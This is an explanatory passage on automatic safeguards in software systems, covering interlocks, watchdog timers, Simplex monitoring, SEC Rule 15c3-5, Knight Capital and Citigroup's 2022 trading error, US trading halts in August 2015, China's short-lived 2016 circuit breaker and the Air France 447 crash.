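This argument for leaving old code alone is much weaker for security flaws, because an attacker can deliberately create the rare conditions that trigger a flaw and can now use AI to identify them. If outsiders cannot reach the program, as with a controller inside a sealed machine, there is usually more time to test a repair, and sometimes a good case for not making one.

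The tools are best at finding errors with an unmistakable symptom, such as a crash or a read beyond the end of a list. CrowdStrike's error was of this kind. They are less good at finding a rule that is wrong but works as written. Robodebt's program made no arithmetic error when it divided a yearly income by 26, so a search for crashes would have found nothing.

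## Automatic safeguards in place of a human check

Some errors get past everyone who writes, tests and releases a program. If the program then acts faster than a person can react, only another automatic device can stop it. Such devices are older than software. In a microwave oven, switches cut the power when somebody opens the door, regardless of the timer.

An automatic safeguard measures something and acts when the measurement passes a limit. It misses any error that does not affect what it measures.

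| Safeguard | What it watches | What triggers it | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interlock | The position of a part, such as a door or turntable | The part is in an unsafe position | Cuts the power or blocks a movement | Dangers that do not involve that part |
| Hard limit | Each action before it takes effect | The action is too large, too frequent or at an unreasonable price | Rejects the action | Wrong actions below the limit |
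| Circuit breaker | The combined effect of recent actions | Losses, failures or price changes reach a threshold | Stops all activity for a time | Harm done before the threshold |
| Watchdog timer | A regular signal from the program | The signal does not arrive in time | Restarts the computer | Wrong output from a program that keeps running |
| Independent monitor | The condition of the machine that the program controls | The machine is about to become unrecoverable | Hands control to a simpler program | False sensor readings, and errors in the simpler program |
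| Safe shutdown | Signs of a fault | Any fault it can recognise | Puts the machine in a harmless state, such as all signals at red | Unrecognised faults, and harm caused by stopping |
| Staged rollout with automatic reversal | The first machines to receive a change | They fail more often than the others | Restores the old version | Errors that need conditions those machines have not met |

A safeguard can also act when it shouldn't. The interlock on the A320's spoilers, for example, kept them from deploying when the crew at Warsaw urgently needed them.

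### Silent programs and wrong output

A watchdog timer might count down from one second, and a working program keeps resetting it before it reaches zero. If the program gets stuck, the resets stop and the timer restarts the computer. But the timer receives only the resets, so it cannot detect errors in the program's calculations. Knight Capital's order router was running at full speed while it bought unwanted shares, so it could have reset a watchdog timer on time all morning.

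Restarting a program that has stopped responding helps only if whatever triggered the failure is gone. NATS's flight-plan program would have received the same plan again after a restart. A watchdog timer can also miss a failure if the task that resets it keeps running while the task doing the important work is stuck.

A safeguard has to compare output with something else to catch errors in it. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method called Simplex, which pairs a complicated program with a much simpler one. The complicated program normally runs the machine because it performs better. A monitor keeps checking whether the simple program could still bring the machine to safety, and gives it control just before that becomes impossible.

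Suppose a driverless delivery vehicle has a top speed of 20 metres per second, and its simple program can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance from speed v with deceleration b is v²/2b, which is 40 metres at top speed. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another 2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to hand control to the simple program when an obstacle is 42 metres away, unless the vehicle has already slowed down. This rule applies whatever the reason the complicated program has failed to brake.

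Engineers have less to prove with this design than with a vote between several full versions, which can share a mistake. They have to show only that the monitor, the simple program and the switch work, and all three can be small enough to check thoroughly. But the calculation still depends on assumptions about the world. If rain halves the vehicle's braking power, the vehicle will still be moving at about 14 metres per second when it reaches the obstacle.

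### Reversing a bad change

In a staged rollout with automatic reversal, a program compares machines that have a new version with those that don't. If the updated machines crash more often, the program restores their old version and stops the release.

The first stage has to be large enough to reveal the error. If an error crashes one machine in 1,000 each day, a one-day trial on 100 machines has about a 10 per cent chance of producing a crash, while a trial on 3,000 machines has about a 95 per cent chance. But adding machines does not help if none of them meets the conditions that trigger the error, as with Microsoft's gateway update.

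A company also has to be able to reverse a change, so it needs to test the return to the old version as well as the change itself. Even in a staged release, the first computers to receive CrowdStrike's faulty file would have crashed before they could download a replacement. Knight made its failure worse by restoring an old version of its software.

### The US market access rule

The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which requires American brokers to place automatic checks between their trading programs and the market. These checks must be able to block an order before it leaves the firm if it would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because the price or size is unreasonable or because the order duplicates another.

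The rule also requires the firm to review the controls regularly and its chief executive to certify every year that they comply.

Knight was subject to the rule when its router failed in August 2012, but several of the controls were missing. The SEC and WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's summary of the case, list these among others:

- Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.
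- Its financial controls could not block orders that took the whole firm over its capital limit.
- It had no control that would halt a system because the system was behaving abnormally.

The first of these would have been the most direct protection. A separate program could have added up the shares sent out for each customer's order and blocked any beyond the number the customer wanted. It could have worked without any information about the router's faulty function, but it would have had to keep its own count because the router's was not working.

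A functioning capital limit would have acted later but covered more kinds of error. At the average rate Knight's unwanted positions grew, a $100 million limit, for example, would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If the router had traded more slowly, the limit would have taken longer to stop it, but at the same position size. A size limit is therefore useful when nobody knows in advance how fast a failure will develop.

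According to the SEC, when Knight reviewed its safeguards, it largely listed existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, instead of considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. This kind of review cannot reveal that a needed control is missing. The rule also lets firms choose their own limits, and a limit can formally comply but still be too high to stop a serious mistake.

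### Hard limits and warnings at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's systems stopped most of the order, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. The immediate cause was a typing mistake, but the case shows in unusual detail how automatic checks performed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervise the bank's conduct and its financial soundness, fined it almost £62 million in total.

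The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the mistake to two adjacent boxes for entering the order, one for its value in dollars and the other for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million in the box for units, each of which was worth about $7,684.

The screen had a field for the value of the order, which should have revealed the mistake. But the program could not get the index price from its data supplier, so it used a default price of −1. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

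A window then opened with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them reported hard limits, which the trader could not override. The other 646 were warnings, which the trader dismissed with one click, without scrolling down.

The table uses the FCA's figures to show what happened to the order's 349 parts, one for each share. The values do not add up exactly because of rounding.

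| What happened | Number of parts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits blocked them at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading program rejected them because data were missing or markets were closed | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading program began to sell them, then suspended them | 242 | $163bn |
| They were still active when the trader cancelled the order | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Total entered | 349 | $444bn |

The hard limits worked, but they applied to each part of the order rather than the whole. They blocked any part worth more than $2 billion or containing more than 200 million shares. With 349 parts, an order worth almost $700 billion could have passed the dollar limit. The bank's New York desk had a hard limit of $4 billion on whole orders, and a similar limit had existed there since 2013. The $4 billion limit would have blocked the entire order in London.

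London had only a warning about the whole order's value, set to appear above $100 million. The warning was triggered, but it relied on the same missing price data as the screen, so it showed only that the value could not be found. It was also at the bottom of the list of 711 warnings. This was a common-cause failure, because one missing piece of data disabled two checks. If the program had blocked the order because its value was unknown, the missing data would have caused only a delay.

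After the warnings, the trader had to confirm the order in another window. It showed a total of about $196 billion for the remaining parts of the order, and the trader clicked "OK", so the excessive number of warnings cannot fully explain the mistake.

After that, the trading program's design limited the damage. It spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only a small part of the order when the trader noticed. It also suspended many parts of the order automatically. One of its controls stopped selling a share whose price had moved by 15 per cent. The bank had raised this threshold from 5 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. The FCA found that the lower threshold would have suspended more of the order.

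The people monitoring the trading contributed very little. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. As European prices fell, that desk phoned other traders and checked the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

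The mistake cost Citigroup $48 million. Within two weeks, the bank added a $4 billion hard limit on whole orders in London and reduced the limit on each part of an order from $2 billion to $250 million. The $4 billion limit is still about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would allow an order ten times too large. A much lower limit would catch more mistakes, but it would block genuine large orders until someone with authority raised it.

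### When safeguards set each other off

Stock exchanges have automatic limits for the market as a whole. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced a system that halts trading in a single share or fund if its price moves too far too fast. Moise and Flaherty (2017) explain in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that the system sets a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. If trading reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, the exchange halts trading for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

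On 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply around the opening. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the New York Stock Exchange, counts 1,278 trading halts that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. Of the 1,278 halts, 1,061 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange at a price that should follow the value of their holdings. Seventy-nine securities on one exchange had five or more halts each.

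The rules themselves caused many of the halts. For large shares and funds, the band was 10 per cent either way for the first 15 minutes and then narrowed to 5 per cent. A fund could fall from $100 to $90 soon after the opening without leaving the band. If it was still at $90 after 9.45, it could rise only to $94.50 before it reached the new upper limit. One trader described the result to the exchange as "elevator down" and "stairs up". More than 60 per cent of the day's halts occurred when prices were rising, and most of those came after the bands had narrowed.

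The system could also start from a bad price. If a fund had not yet traded, the system used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. For a fund worth $50, the best buyer early in the morning might offer $10 and the best seller might ask $150. The midpoint would be $80, so the first sensible trade, at $50, would be far outside the band. Wilson and colleagues report an analysis in which using the previous day's closing price instead reduced spurious halts by 80 to 90 per cent.

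Other safeguards then made it harder for prices to recover. Market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, used programs that could no longer price a fund reliably when trading in the shares it held had stopped. Some of these programs probably treated the extreme prices as faulty data and shut themselves down, as their designers intended. Others reached the limits that the market access rule requires, and someone had to override those limits by hand before the firm could trade more. Each firm's safeguard was sensible, but together they removed buyers who could have helped prices recover.

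The New York Stock Exchange had an interest in this explanation, because some critics blamed its slow opening that morning. The firms it interviewed also had reason to blame the rules for their withdrawal. But *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, a study by Gerig and Murphy of the SEC staff, also found that a surge in trading and a lack of firms willing to take the other side both contributed to the halts in funds. The halts did not cause the first wave of selling, which had begun before the market opened.

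A separate circuit breaker is meant to stop the whole US market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent. It was not triggered that morning, although a large fund that follows the index fell by 7.8 per cent. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces an SEC staff summary, the official index fell by only 5.2 per cent because many shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange and the index still used their closing prices from the previous Friday. The lack of a halt may have been lucky, because a halt could have held the market near its lowest point. The fund reached its low by 9.35 and was back above its opening price by 9.40.

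The exchanges later rewrote the rules for reopening. Previously, if a share's main exchange had not reopened trading after ten minutes, other exchanges could resume it, and trading could briefly restart without a price band. The amendment, published in the Federal Register as *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment to the National Market* (2017), required all the other exchanges to wait until the main exchange had reopened trading and a new band was in place. The only exception was a technical failure at the main exchange.

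### China's four-day circuit breaker

On 1 January 2016, after a stock market crash the previous summer, China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole market. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300 share index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would stop it for the rest of the day.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports when the index reached the circuit breaker's two thresholds. On 4 January, the first trading day, it reached the first at 1.12 p.m. and the second at 1.33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached the first at 9.42 a.m. and the second at 9.58. Excluding the pause, the market was open for about 13 minutes that day. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker from 8 January.

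The program did what its designers had specified, but they had apparently underestimated how traders would react to it. Someone who expects trading to stop has a reason to sell first, even at a poor price. This selling pushes the index closer to the threshold and gives others the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's two thresholds were so close together that a further fall of only about 2.1 per cent after the first pause would close the market for the day. In the US, the second threshold is a 13 per cent fall, so the market has to drop another 6.5 per cent after the first pause to reach it.

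Jian and colleagues found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared a threshold. They found no such pattern in a comparison period without the breaker, when the index also fell steeply. This is fairly direct evidence of a magnet effect, although the breaker existed for only four trading days. Ordinary volatility did not rise near the threshold, but it did in US data from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an account of research by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, 2024).

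Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reports that China's regulator accepted that the circuit breaker had done more harm than good, but denied that it was the main reason for the fall. Both could be true, because a magnet effect speeds up a fall that has already begun.

Chen recommends wider circuit breaker thresholds in markets where prices normally move a lot. He also thinks a breaker should respond to signs that the market has stopped working, such as disorderly trading, and not just to a large fall in prices. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash was closer to this idea, because the exchange's program imposed it when the waiting orders would have moved the price too far at once.

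### What a safeguard needs

A safeguard needs to be independent of the system it guards. Separate programs are not independent if they share data, as Citigroup's warning and screen did, or definitions, as CrowdStrike's checker and rule-writing tool did. An independent safeguard measures the result in a different way, as a physical switch on a turntable does. The reactions of other safeguards can still interfere with an independent one, so exchanges and large firms also need to test what happens when many safeguards act at once.

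The controls for stopping a system also need testing. Citigroup's trader noticed a problem at 9.07 but needed several attempts to cancel the order and only succeeded at 9.10. At the average rate of selling, the delay added about $350 million of sales. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised the bank for testing each of its systems separately and never following an order through all of them. Tests should also cover restarting, because the halts of August 2015 did much of their harm when trading resumed.

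An automatic safeguard also needs a safe state in which to stop the system. A radiation machine can switch off its beam, and a trading program can stop sending orders. For other systems, the safe state is only a partial stop. A benefit agency that doubts its debt calculations, for example, can stop demanding money while still paying claimants.

An aircraft cannot safely shut down in flight, because something must keep flying it, but engineers can provide a simpler form of control as a backup. Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controls were based on those of the older 747. On many aircraft the last fallback is the pilot, who may have very little time. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected because the readings disagreed, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand at night. They pulled the nose up until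 the wings lost lift, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

Disconnecting was a reasonable response to unreliable data, but it gave the pilots control before they understood the problem. The false readings lasted less than a minute. A simpler program that held the nose angle and engine power steady for that long, without using the speed sensors, might have given the pilots time to work out what had happened.

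People also need authority to make the decisions an automatic safeguard leaves to them. A firm can name someone in advance on every shift who may stop the system without asking permission, and who will not be punished if the alarm turns out to be false. That person should not be able to raise a hard limit alone, because under pressure the limit would become only a warning again.
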